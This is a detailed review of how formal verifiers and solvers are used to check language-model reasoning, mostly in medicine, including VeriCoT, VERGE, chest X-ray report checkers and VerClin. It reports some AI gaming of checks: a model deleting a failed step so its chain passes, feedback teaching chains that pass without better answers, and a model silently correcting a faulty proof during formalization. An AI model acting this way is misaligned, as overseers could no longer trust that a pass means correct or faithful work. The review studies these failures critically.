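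An and colleagues report "soundness" above 99%. In logic, a sound checker never approves what is false by its own rules. Here, soundness means the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals. The researchers ran 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, 377 of them valid, three times each, for a total of 1,689 decisions. The system wrongly approved an answer in 10 of them, so its soundness was 99.4%.

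A system that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure, so the share of valid answers a system confirms matters just as much. This system confirmed only 169 of 1,131, or 14.9%. Its approvals were correct 94.4% of the time (169 of 179), which also matters to anyone relying on them.

| Method | Wrong approvals, of 558 | Valid answers confirmed, of 1,131 | Share of approvals that were right |
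|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must agree, then solver | 10 | 169 | 94.4% |
| One translation, then solver | 27 | 317 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges that must agree, no solver | 30 | 366 | 92.4% |

With a single translation, the solver did about as well as three judges working without formal logic. Requiring agreement cut wrong approvals by almost two thirds, but also cut valid approvals by nearly half. An and colleagues defend this trade-off because an unconfirmed answer can go to a person or back to the chatbot for revision, whereas a wrong approval may reach a customer.

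Nobody had corrected the translated policies in this test. In a separate case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human correction reduced wrong approvals from 2 to 0 and raised confirmed answers from 11 to 20 out of 44. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because the reviewers used some of the test questions while making their corrections. The policy first denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and much later lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The reviewers found that the automatic translation had made the first rule absolute. The same mistake could easily occur with a medical guideline that lists contraindications in one chapter and exceptions in another.

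### Shared errors and accumulating errors

Agreement between translations removes random slips but not shared mistakes. In Amazon's test, the system wrongly approved 27 of 558 invalid answers (4.8%) with one translation and 10 with three. If three translations each led to a wrong approval 4.8% of the time, independently of one another, all three would do so together about once in 9,000 cases, and the test would probably have produced no wrong approvals.

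Some of these shared errors presumably came from the policy rules, which the system translates only once and uses with all three translations of the answer. Others may arise because language models learn from similar text, so several models may all give an ambiguous sentence its most common reading, even if the author meant a rarer one.

A long rule set is also harder to translate without error, because every rule must be right. Suppose a translator gets each rule right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The chance of getting all the rules right is about 82% for 20 rules (0.99²⁰) and about 53% for 64. To have a 99% chance of getting all 20 right, the translator would need to get each one right about 99.95% of the time. If the errors are not independent, the chance for 20 rules could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. It is higher when errors cluster in a few documents, because more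 of the other documents are then free of errors.

### Disagreement as a sign of ambiguity

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) look for faults in the original text by comparing repeated translations of it. If a model translates the same sentence in different ways, the sentence itself may be unclear. They tested their system, VERIMED, on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each requirement into logic five times, and the Z3 solver compared every pair of formulas.

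The comparison flagged 12 requirements. One required the dialysis fluid's temperature to be in the range of 33 to 40°C. Some formulas included both end points, some excluded both and some included only one, so the solver returned 33°C and 40°C as cases where the formulas differed. Two requirements set one threshold for detecting air in the blood at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another at "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which applied at exactly 200 mL/min.

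The system gave these cases to the model, asked it to reword the requirement, and repeated the test. Each of the 12 requirements eventually produced five equivalent formulas. This agreement shows that the model translates the new wording consistently, but it may have put the boundary on the wrong side. VERIMED therefore passes the reworded text to an engineer, who has to know what the machine should do.

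Another result points to a mistake that repeated translation would probably miss. One requirement is that the machine divert dialysis fluid away from the filter when the fluid's electrical conductivity leaves the permitted limits. Another is that conductivity "must be within 12.5 to 16.0 mS/cm". VERIMED's formula encodes this range as a fact that always holds, which makes the diversion requirement redundant because conductivity could then never leave the range. The engineers more plausibly meant the range as a target and the diversion as the response when the machine misses it. The logic VERIMED uses cannot distinguish "must be" from "is". Hall and Eiers treat a redundancy flag as a prompt for review, which seems right.

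VERIMED also simplifies anything involving time. For example, it reduces "the blood pump stops and remains stopped" to a condition on the machine's current state.

A set of formulas can be free of contradictions and still be wrong. Hall and Eiers altered each of the 64 requirements by hand, and every altered set remained consistent, even when the change reversed what the machine should do if the fluid became too cold. The system detected 63 of the 64 changes, but only by comparing each altered formula with the original. Someone translating a guideline for the first time has no correct formula to compare with.

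The researchers also tested whether the solver's output helps a model correct its answers to 65 questions about what the dialysis machine must do. Without feedback, the solver accepted 55.4% of the answers. It eventually accepted 80% when the researchers gave the model only a list of the requirements its answer had broken, and 98.5% when they added a counterexample. The solver accepts answers that are consistent with VERIMED's formulas, so it would reject a faithful answer to a requirement that had been mistranslated.

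### Translating the formula back

A bilingual reader can test a translation by turning it back into the original language. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, automate a version of this test:

1. A language model translates a sentence into a formula.
2. In a separate call, the model translates the formula back into English without seeing the original sentence.
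3. In a third call, it translates this new English into a second formula.
4. A solver checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

If they differ, a model compares the four texts and picks the first step that seems to have gone wrong. The system then repeats that step and all later steps, for up to three rounds.

The test used 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Before any repair, the two formulas matched for 45% to 66% of the rules, depending on the model and the type of rule. When one model performed every step, repair raised this to between 78% and 86%. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and usually attributed the error to the first translation. When Claude Opus 4.6 did the diagnosis instead, the share of traffic rules with matching formulas rose from 83% to 91%.

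The solver never compares either formula with the original sentence. Suppose the first translation of the drug warning drops the exception and yields "if R, then not P". The model accurately translates this back as "do not prescribe in renal impairment", and then into "if R, then not P" again. The two formulas match even though both omit the exception. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

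To see how much it matters, they had a smaller language model compare each original rule with its back-translation. It flagged a change in meaning in about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 28% of those whose formulas didn't. A match is therefore some evidence that the meaning was preserved, but these estimates are rough because such models tend to put too much weight on shared words.

For some rules, every attempt at repair failed. These rules typically had exceptions, nested "and" and "or" conditions, or a numerical limit that depended on another quantity, all of which are common in dosing instructions.

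### Checking the sentence's grammar

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) compares a language model's logical translation directly with the original sentence, without using a language model to judge the match. Its software uses a large hand-written grammar of English to find the sentence's possible meanings. For "every student read a book", it finds one meaning in which the students may have read different books and another in which they all read the same one. Fixed rules turn each meaning into a formula, and a solver checks whether the translation is equivalent to any of these formulas. The software rejects a translation only after a complete search of the meanings it can handle, and abstains if the search is incomplete.

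Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas. Half of the formulas were correct, and half contained a single deliberate error. FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly. The best language-model judge accepted nearly all the correct formulas but caught only half of the errors.

On two other sets of sentences, a round-trip check rejected only 22% and 16% of the faulty formulas. The check translated each formula into English and back, so an accurate translator would reproduce any error in it. Clark and Katz used small models for this comparison, but more accurate translation by larger models would not remove the problem.

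The new method achieves its accuracy by often giving no answer. Clark and Katz used it to screen the premises of logic problems before a reasoning program solved them. Every answer was right on all three benchmarks, but the system answered only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the problems, because one unapproved sentence blocks the whole problem. A single medical case may involve dozens of sentences, so the share of cases answered could be much lower.

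FOL-Proof also accepts readings that are grammatical but unnatural. In five cases it approved a formula meaning "no A is P" for a sentence of the form "some A is not P". The same reading would turn "some patients do not tolerate this drug" into a claim that no patient tolerates it. Its grammar covers sentence structure but doesn't define how low a filtration rate has to be to count as renal impairment. The software doesn't recognize synonyms either, so someone has to set the vocabulary for each field in advance.

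### "Verified" by example

The clinical functions in CodeClinic come closer to testing what medical terms mean, but the method is weaker than proof. Ossowski and colleagues gave a language model written guidelines for 63 intensive care concepts, such as organ failure scores, along with a database of patient records from a Boston hospital. For each concept, the model had to write a Python function that extracts the relevant facts about a patient.

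A second model then used the function to answer about 100 questions with known answers. If at least 90% of the answers were right, the system labeled the function "verified" and stored it. Otherwise it returned the errors to the first model for another attempt. If no version reached 90%, the system kept the best one. Repeated attempts on the same questions tend to inflate the score, because a function may fit those patients rather than the concept.

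A small model answered 45.3% of new test questions correctly with these functions and 38.1% without them, so the functions helped but did not make its answers reliable. Some of the remaining errors may come from the model rather than the functions.

Labelled examples have an advantage over round trips and repeated translation because the known answers come from definitions that other researchers had already programmed for this database. A function based on the wrong definition of sepsis will therefore give wrong answers and fail. A hundred examples can still miss a rare exception. The guidelines also carry a risk, because a language model wrote them from published medical literature.

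### The argument that faithful translation is impossible in general

The mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that no amount of engineering will solve this problem completely. They distinguish between two tasks. In the first, an AI system starts from a theorem that someone has already translated correctly and looks for any proof that Lean accepts, using a written proof as a guide. In the second, it has to translate the whole text, including the argument, without changing its meaning. Success at the first task establishes the theorem but leaves the written proof unchecked.

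In one example, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factorized the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct factors in its Lean version, so Lean accepted a proof of the right theorem while the written argument remained wrong.

They found similar mismatches in a much larger proof. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", or stop being smooth after a finite time. It published the argument both in prose and in Lean. At one step, the prose bounds the size of a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The corresponding Lean result needs m + 5, so it is a weaker claim. At another step, the prose and the Lean code give different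 bounds on a pressure term and reach them by different arguments.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem. They object that Lean has not checked the stronger limits in the prose, so anyone who wants to use those intermediate results elsewhere still has to read the prose argument. They do not claim that the prose is wrong, and the stronger limits may well be true.

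The general argument begins with a textbook example. The textbook lists many polynomial equations, each with a parameter n. For one of them, it defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. It then defines r as 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is easy, but the statement makes sense only if N exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, N does not exist and r is undefined.

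Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every equation on such a list, whether N exists. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide in every case whether a given computer program will ever stop, which is known as the halting problem. Even a machine that could solve the halting problem could not always decide whether N exists. Bastounis and colleagues also construct harder problems, with no upper limit on difficulty, by using more complicated definitions of N. They conclude that a translator that always returns either a faithful translation or a correct statement that none exists would have to solve all of these problems.

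Lean's acceptance of the proof does not help, because Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, the equation x + y = n has a solution for every n (x = n, y = 0), so N does not exist. Lean still sets N to 0, r becomes 1, and the proof compiles.

The theorem applies to a translator that must always answer and must handle every possible text. It does not apply to one that may abstain, as Amazon's system and FOL-Proof often do. A translator could also write "if N exists" into the formula without settling whether N exists. Under the theorem's definition, this is a failure to resolve the ambiguity, but the translation would be perfectly good for many purposes.

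The theorem also doesn't apply to suitably restricted texts. If a dosing rule refers to the lowest of five available doses that meets stated limits, a program can check all five to find out whether such a dose exists. People who translate guidelines can't solve the halting problem either, but they can still translate a dosing rule correctly. The theorem rules out a perfect translator for all of mathematics, but it can't be used to predict how often a system will mistranslate a page of clinical guidance.

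Experience with using AI to translate text into formal logic is not reassuring. In spring 2026, according to Bastounis and colleagues, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, relying mainly on other AI models to check that the translations were faithful. Members of the Lean community soon found serious errors. One reviewer could not find a single accurate statement in a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the target statements done.

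Missing values can also cause errors in simple hospital rules. Suppose a rule refers to a patient's highest potassium reading this week, but the laboratory hasn't measured potassium. Software that returns 0 as the maximum of an empty list will classify the level as not too high, and a proof about the rule will still hold for that patient. A program can easily check whether a reading exists, but only if whoever translated the rule thought to require one.

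## Checking a model's written clinical reasoning

A guideline needs translating only once, but a model writes a new explanation for every patient, so a checker has to translate and test each explanation. Several research groups have built such checkers since 2025. Most combine a language model with a solver or fixed rules, and the value of a "verified" verdict depends on which decisions the language model makes.

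### How VeriCoT checks a chain of thought

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, describe a checker for reasoning about ordinary text, including biomedical questions. They presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. VeriCoT starts with an empty set of accepted statements and goes through the chain of thought one step at a time:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If repeated attempts fail, the step counts as untranslatable.
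2. The solver Z3 tests whether the accepted statements rule the formula out. If they do, the step is a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted statements entail the formula. If they do, the step passes.
4. If they neither entail it nor rule it out, a language model proposes the missing premises, taking them from the question, a source document or common sense, and translates them too. Z3 discards any that conflict with the accepted statements.
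5. Z3 tests again whether the formula follows. If it does, the step passes, and the step and its new premises join the accepted statements. If it doesn't, the step is "ungrounded".

The whole chain passes only if every step does. Another language model can optionally assess whether the new premises are acceptable. The language models therefore determine the meaning of each step and the assumptions, and the solver checks only whether one formula follows from or conflicts with others.

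Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an invented benefits case. Charlie was born in 2005, and the chain of thought states that he is at most 18 in 2023. The case doesn't give his age, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. This gives 2023 − 2005 = 18, and the step passes.

The paper is wrong that the checker would have found a contradiction if the chain had incorrectly given Charlie's age as "at most 15". An age of 10 satisfies both the premise and the wrong step. To find a contradiction, the checker would need another premise, that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one, which makes Charlie at least 17. Without it, the wrong step is only ungrounded. Even finding a contradiction can therefore depend on which premises the model supplies.

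The model also added a premise in a biomedical example, where it helped expose an error. The question was whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, could help deliver drugs. The chain of thought included the claim that the pores admit molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass, and the conclusion that they also admit large therapeutic polymers. Z3 reported a contradiction because the model had added that such polymers weigh more than 1,000 daltons. A reader could easily have missed this flaw.

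### What a pass predicts

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on logic puzzles, biomedical questions with research abstracts as sources, and questions about US tax law. The percentages for rejected chains in this table were calculated from their other figures.

| Questions | Chains that passed | Right answers among passed chains | Right answers among rejected chains | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
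| Logic puzzles (400) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| Biomedical (340) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| Tax law (367) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

They call a pass a strong predictor of a right answer. That is true of the puzzles, which contain all the facts and rules needed to solve them. In the biomedical test, about 86 chains passed, and about 72 or 73 of those had the right answer. If passing had nothing to do with being right, we would expect about 70, and chance could easily explain that small a difference.

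A checker can still be useful if it finds bad reasoning behind a right answer. One rejected puzzle chain reached the right answer but included an unnecessary claim that no animal ate another beyond the cases given in the puzzle. For the biomedical chains, though, the researchers used a language model, not medical experts, to assess the premises. The model classified about 13% of the premises supposedly taken from the source texts as having no basis in them. VeriCoT depends heavily on adding premises, and with that step switched off, only 2.9% of the biomedical chains passed.

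Ungrounded steps were the most common reason for failure. Some steps failed because the logic cannot express them. In one tax case, the chain noted that "there might be jurisdictional implications", and the software could not translate "might". When the researchers told the model that the step had failed, it deleted the step and the chain passed. The deletion did no harm in that case, but "this might be an early infection" could be the most important sentence in a medical explanation.

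Feedback also raised the pass rate without improving the answers. On the biomedical questions, the fullest version of the feedback raised the share of chains that passed from 25.3% to 36.9%, but the share of correct answers fell from 81.4% to 80.5%. The model had learned to write chains that pass, which is easier than answering the questions correctly.

All these results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. A current model would probably translate more steps successfully and give better answers. But it would still choose the premises, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can't guarantee that either the premises or the original reasoning is correct.

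### Newer checkers

VeriCoT continues after a failed step, whereas the later *LogicTrack* (2026) goes back at the first failure so that the error can't spread through the rest of the chain. *VeryTrace* (2026) combines fixed checks with audits by a language model, and was tested on mathematics, planning and family relationships. *NSF-CoT* (Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues, 2026) addresses the separate problem of whether the written steps reflect what produced the answer.

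*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) formalizes only some of the claims in an answer. A language model splits the answer into single claims and sorts them into six types. The Z3 solver checks the mathematical, logical and temporal claims, and a panel of language-model judges checks the commonsense, vague and probabilistic ones. This avoids forcing a word like "likely" into a formula that can only be true or false. But many clinical claims are probabilistic or vague, so the judges would check much of a medical answer.

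VERGE then combines the verdicts into one score. A claim scores 1.0 if the solver proves it, 0.9 if the judges support it, 0.7 if it is only possible and 0 if it contradicts the context. VERGE averages these scores, lowers the average when they vary widely, and accepts the answer if the result is at least 0.75 and the answer doesn't contradict itself. If the judges support every claim and the solver proves none, the answer scores 0.9 and can pass. Someone who sees only the final verdict can't tell whether the solver proved any of the claims. VERGE improved accuracy on most of its benchmarks, but none of them was specifically medical.

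In *Sequent-Prover* (October 2026), Ganguly, Chen and colleagues trained the models themselves to use the solver. A model writes a program for Z3, reads the result, then corrects and reruns the program before answering. For training, the researchers kept the attempts that reached the right answer with a nontrivial program that ran and used the facts of the question. They tested the models on 7,254 questions from 37 benchmarks, including the medical exam collections MedQA and MedMCQA. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 85.6% to 97.0%, and the share of questions it got right on all four attempts rose from 64.1% to 91.7%.

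The largest gains were on logic puzzles, where the question includes the premises. A medical exam question usually describes a patient and omits the medical knowledge needed to answer it. The model has to write that knowledge into the solver program, so Z3 can confirm only that the answer follows from what the model wrote. High exam accuracy is evidence that a model knows medicine, but the proof adds little to that evidence. Ganguly and colleagues state that no automatic check can certify that a program preserves the meaning of the question.

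### Findings and diagnoses in chest X-ray reports

Radiology reports suit this kind of checking better than free-form explanations because they already separate evidence from conclusions. The "Findings" section describes what is visible in the image, and the "Impression" section gives the diagnoses. The first author of VERGE also led a project on such reports, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification*. Their checker works on reports by vision-language models, which take images as well as text:

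1. The vision-language model looks at a chest X-ray and writes both sections.
2. A second language model turns the Findings into a fixed list of yes-or-no facts.
3. A text search extracts the diagnoses from the Impression.
4. For each possible diagnosis, Z3 tests whether the facts and a knowledge base entail it.

The knowledge base consists of rules linking findings to diagnoses. GPT-5.2 drafted them from clinical guidelines, and clinicians then corrected them.

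Consider pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. The fluid collects in the costophrenic angle, the sharp corner where the diaphragm meets the ribs, and makes it look blunt on an X-ray. Let b stand for "the angle is blunted" and e for "the patient has a pleural effusion". If the Findings mention blunting, Z3 receives three statements:

- b
- if b, then e
- not e

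No situation satisfies all three, so Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", which proves that the facts and the rule entail an effusion. If the Findings don't mention blunting, the first statement becomes "not b". All three can then be true together, so the effusion is not entailed. Comparing this result with the Impression gives one of four verdicts:

| | Impression names an effusion | Impression doesn't name one |
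|---|---|---|
| Findings entail an effusion | Supported | Missed |
| Findings don't entail an effusion | Unsupported | Correctly excluded |

The logic is simple because every finding is already fixed as present or absent, so the solver does little more than check whether a rule's conditions are met. The medical content of the rules matters far more, and this rule is too strong. Scarring of the lung's lining can also blunt the angle, so the solver would prove that a patient with only an old scar has an effusion.

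The knowledge base also contains rules that one diagnosis excludes another. If a report's findings triggered two mutually exclusive diagnoses, the premises would be contradictory and every diagnosis on the list would count as proved, as with the mistyped weight range in the dosing example. Sequent-Prover's definition of entailment includes a test of the premises alone, but Singh and colleagues' formula for the X-ray checker does not.

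The researchers applied the checker to seven vision-language models on five collections of X-rays, and the models failed in different ways. For Llava-Vicuna-7B, the Findings supported only 47% of the diagnoses in the Impression. For Qwen3-VL-8B, they supported 94%, but the model named only 43% of the diagnoses that its findings entailed. MedGemma-27B, a larger model trained for medicine, was more balanced. Its findings supported 79% of its diagnoses, and it named 71% of the diagnoses they entailed. These measurements don't require a radiologist's reference report, so a hospital could also make them in daily use.

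### When silence means absence

In step 2, the software marks a finding as present only if the report clearly affirms it. It treats all other findings as absent, including those the report doesn't mention or describes too vaguely. This is the closed-world assumption, under which any statement not known to be true counts as false. The assumption works well when a list is complete. For example, if a flight isn't on an airport's departure board, it probably doesn't exist.

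Singh and colleagues defend the assumption as standard practice in radiology, where anything a report doesn't mention is taken to be normal. This is reasonable when a radiologist has looked at every part of the image, because an omission then suggests the radiologist saw nothing abnormal. But a model may leave out the costophrenic angle because it never detected the blunting or because its report was too short.

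The software could also record that there is no blunting when the report reads "possible blunting of the left costophrenic angle", which may not count as a clear affirmation, or "the left angle lies outside the image", which certainly doesn't. If the Impression then names an effusion, the checker marks it as unsupported, although the sensible response would be to examine the patient again or take another image.

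Missing information can even prove a conclusion. For example, if a knowledge base had the rule that an X-ray with none of the listed findings is normal, an empty Findings section would entail that the patient's X-ray is normal. VeriCoT, by contrast, rejected the puzzle chain that assumed there were no further eating relationships, because nothing in the text supported that assumption.

### Supported diagnoses that are still wrong

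Singh and colleagues also used the checker as a filter that deletes unsupported diagnoses, and compared the results with the diagnostic labels in two public datasets, CheXpert and NIH-CXR14. For every model, precision (the share of diagnoses that were correct) rose, by 0.2 to 17.8 percentage points, and recall (the share of labelled conditions that the model diagnosed) fell, by 1.0 to 9.2 points.

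The paper also reports "soundness", defined as the share of the Impression's diagnoses that the Findings entail. This should be exactly 1 after filtering, because the filter removes every diagnosis that the Findings don't entail, but the reported values range from 0.93 to 0.98. The paper's "completeness", the share of entailed diagnoses that the Impression names, falls after filtering, although deleting unsupported diagnoses can't affect it.

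The numbers closely fit a different definition of soundness, the share of all yes-or-no decisions that are not false alarms, where the dataset's labels determine which alarms are false. Apart from the use of labels, the evaluation of Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks used the same definition. If the numbers do measure this, they stay below 1 because a diagnosis can follow from the report and still be wrong about the patient.

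On the same reading, the published figures also show how many right and wrong diagnoses the filter removed. These are the results for MedGemma-27B, for every 1,000 decisions about whether a given diagnosis applies to a given image:

| Dataset | Right diagnoses, before and after | Wrong diagnoses, before and after | Precision, before and after | Recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 30, then 17 | 70, then 40 | 30%, then 30% | 14%, then 8% |
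| NIH-CXR14 | 33, then 30 | 50, then 22 | 40%, then 58% | 39%, then 36% |

On NIH-CXR14 the filter removed more than half of the wrong diagnoses and few of the right ones, but on CheXpert it removed both at nearly the same rate. About 70% of the diagnoses it kept on CheXpert were wrong according to the labels, although the solver had proved that each one followed from the Findings. The labels contain errors too, but probably not enough to explain this. The solver has no access to the image, so it can still prove a diagnosis from blunting that the model reported but that isn't there.

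Singh and colleagues consider the loss of recall small, and clinically worthwhile because fewer false diagnoses mean fewer unnecessary scans and procedures. But the model's recall fell from an already low 14% of the labelled conditions to 8%, which does not seem small. Showing unsupported diagnoses to the radiologist with a warning would be safer than deleting them.

The researchers state that their guarantee holds only if the vision-language model described the image correctly, the translation is faithful and the knowledge base is right. They expect radiologists to check the image description. Verification experts examined 100 of the translations and found no errors, although a true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce that result.

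### Matching guidelines to an incomplete history

When a patient describes symptoms in a chat, most of the relevant facts are missing, so treating them all as absent would be reckless. Fan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Refining and Aligning Clinical Reasoning with Health Guidelines via Formal Constraints*, handle missing facts explicitly. Their system, VerClin, which they published in November 2026, gives each condition in a guideline one of four values:

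- entailed, if the conversation establishes it
- contradicted, if the conversation rules it out
- both, if the evidence conflicts
- unknown, if the conversation doesn't settle it

Suppose a guideline applies to patients who have recently travelled a long way and have a swollen calf. If a patient mentions a long flight but nobody has asked about swelling, the combined condition is unknown. It is contradicted only if the patient says the calf isn't swollen.

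VerClin uses these values in a longer process:

1. A language model turns each guideline into conditions that trigger it and conditions that exclude it, and rates its priority from critical to low.
2. A language model turns the conversation into separate facts, each linked to the words it came from.
3. A fixed program, with no language model, matches the facts to the conditions.
4. Where an unknown condition could change the result, a language model judges it from the conversation, and the program repeats the matching.
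5. Several language models, each playing a medical specialist, judge whether each matched guideline really suits the patient. One vote in favour is enough to keep it.
6. GPT-5.2 receives the remaining guidelines and writes the answer.

Fan and colleagues illustrate the idea with an invented patient, a 52-year-old man who has had chest tightness for four days, mainly when climbing stairs. He is slightly short of breath, but his first test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is normal. He has just taken a 13-hour flight, and his left calf is sore. He wants to know if he can go home.

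An answer based on what is most likely could focus on the normal troponin result and send the patient home. VerClin is meant to match guidelines on both heart disease and blood clots, because the flight and the sore calf still matter when troponin is normal. Its answer would advise against discharge until doctors have investigated both. Fan and colleagues wrote this case to explain the design, and it isn't a recorded output of the system.

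To keep unlikely dangers from being overlooked, VerClin ranks the guidelines by a score, lowest first. The score is the sum of 1, a priority number from 0 (critical) to 3 (low), and a match number from 0 (strong) to 2 (weak). A critical guideline with a weak match scores 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, so it appears before a low-priority guideline with a strong match, which scores 1 + 3 + 0 = 4.

Missing facts can still cause harm when they concern exclusions, because an exclusion blocks a guideline only if the conversation establishes it. If a guideline recommends a blood thinner except for patients with internal bleeding, and nobody has mentioned bleeding, the guideline still matches. In practice the program treats the unmentioned danger as absent, much like the X-ray checker, and leaves the language models in later steps to detect the problem.

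The researchers compared VerClin with GPT-5.2 alone and with a simpler retrieval system, which gives the model the five most relevant passages from the same collection of guidelines. Two of the benchmarks come from HealthBench, in which graders score answers to health questions against detailed lists of criteria.

| System | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | LLMEval-Med, reasoning and safety questions |
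|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 40.35 | 46.92 | 85.31 |
| GPT-5.2 with retrieval | 45.71 | 69.89 | 90.52 |
| VerClin | 50.44 | 74.38 | 90.52 |

On HealthBench Professional, most of the improvement over GPT-5.2 alone came from having the guidelines, and formal matching added another 4.5 points. The guidelines came from benchmark material, including scoring criteria. The paper describes excluding the test data, but it also distinguishes guidance written for the case at hand from guidance written for other cases, which suggests some overlap. Retrieval had the same advantage, so comparing the two systems is still useful, but neither score measures how well they would work with a hospital's own guidelines.

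The researchers also corrected VerClin's rules after studying failures on the target benchmarks, an advantage that retrieval lacked. Without these corrections, VerClin's score on HealthBench Professional fell to 69.45, just below retrieval. Removing the model's judgments of unknown conditions caused a larger drop of 8.65 points, to 65.56. Formal matching alone left too many conditions unresolved to be useful, so the system's success depends on the model's judgments, which are not formally proven.

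Nothing checks the final answer either. GPT-5.2 is told to include the accepted guidelines, but it can omit or misstate them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a reader can trace guideline-based advice back to its source and to the patient's words. This helps a doctor review the advice, but it does not verify the answer.

### A "formal proof" made of model opinions

Zhang and Kong (2025), in *Haibu Mathematical-Medical Intelligent Agent*, make a much bolder claim for a system that has no solver. Their software breaks administrative tasks, such as auditing hospital payments or reviewing insurance claims, into small steps with cited evidence. They write that the resulting chain "can be treated as a formal proof", and call its starting rules axioms and its stored results theorems.

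In the published algorithm, the proof check consists of calls to a language model. The software uses one call to judge whether the plan makes sense. For every step, it uses another to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion and a third to look for logical fallacies. It uses a last call to judge whether the final answer follows. If no call reports a problem, the software returns "Certification Passed".

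A proof checker accepts a step if it fits a fixed rule, so anyone can rerun the check and get the same result. Here, a language model judges the reasoning instead. Zhang and Kong recognize that the model can be wrong and suggest running it several times, but models may repeat the same mistake, as they do in translation. Storing approved chains of reasoning as theorems adds another risk, because the software can then apply one wrongly approved chain to many later cases.

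The system may still be a good reviewer. Zhang and Kong report that it found over 98% of errors with fewer than 1% false alarms. They tested it on artificial cases written by language models, in which they had inserted errors such as a penicillin prescription for a patient with a penicillin allergy. Real records contain subtler mistakes, and a detection rate on artificial cases is not a formal guarantee.

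### Consistent, supported and true

A claim is consistent with a patient's record if nothing in the record rules it out. It is supported if the record, together with stated premises, entails it, and true if it describes the patient correctly. A model's report that a patient has a pleural effusion can have these properties in different combinations:

| What the Findings contain and what is happening in the patient | Consistent | Supported | True |
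|---|---|---|---|
| Blunting reported; fluid caused it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blunting reported; an old scar caused it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blunting not reported; the patient has fluid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Blunting not reported; the patient has no fluid | Yes | No | No |

A consistency check would pass all four reports. The entailment test passes the first two, one of which is wrong, and rejects the third, which is right.

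*Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs* (Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler, 2026) measures how far support and truth can diverge. It uses three intensive-care scoring systems that turn measurements into points by fixed rules. Under one of them, SOFA, a platelet count of at least 50 but below 100 (in thousands per microlitre of blood) scores 2 points, and a count of 150 or more scores 0. An ordinary program can therefore work out every correct step from a patient's data without a solver or a language-model judge.

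Each step received two scores. Derivation correctness means the step follows from the model's own previous step according to the guideline. Value correctness means the number matches the patient's data. If a model misreads a platelet count of 90 as 190 and therefore assigns no points, the derivation is correct but the value is wrong.

Llama 70B, given the rules and one worked example in its instructions, derived the total SOFA score correctly from its own earlier steps for 89% of patients, but reached the right total for only 24%. A much smaller Llama model, trained on 15,000 worked examples, scored 100% and 98% on the same two measures. So a model can learn to apply fixed numerical rules reliably, although a calculator applies them perfectly. Staniek and colleagues trained the model because they also wanted it to learn exceptions from doctors' corrections, though the corrections in the study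 were simulated. They left out guidelines that depend on clinical judgement, imaging or descriptions of symptoms.

They also asked the models to predict each patient's scores for the next 24 hours, which early detection of sepsis requires. The trained model still always derived the total correctly from its predicted values, but that total matched the patient's actual score only 20% of the time. It also applied the definition of sepsis to its own predictions without error, yet identified only 26% of the patients who went on to meet that definition.

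## Diagnosis, uncertainty and models of the body

A checker can confirm that a diagnosis follows from stated findings and rules, but doctors seldom have rules that determine the diagnosis. They usually choose the explanation that best fits the evidence, which the next test result may change. Proofs can capture only part of this reasoning. Proofs about treatment face a further difficulty because they need a mathematical description of how the patient's body will respond.

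### Four kinds of inference

A hypothetical patient, a 58-year-old man, has sudden, severe chest pain. The electrical trace of his heart (ECG) has the pattern typical of a blocked heart artery, so the doctor diagnoses a heart attack. Then a nurse measures his blood pressure in both arms and finds it much lower in the left. This suggests a tear in the wall of the aorta, the main artery leaving the heart, and a scan confirms it. Such a tear can cut off blood to the heart muscle and produce the same ECG pattern. The clot-dissolving drugs that help in some heart attacks could kill this patient.

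The doctor's first diagnosis was reasonable, and the facts behind it are all still true. To see why it failed anyway, it helps to separate four kinds of inference:

- **Deduction** draws a conclusion that the premises entail. If nobody with a torn aorta may receive a clot-dissolving drug, and this man has a torn aorta, then he may not receive one.
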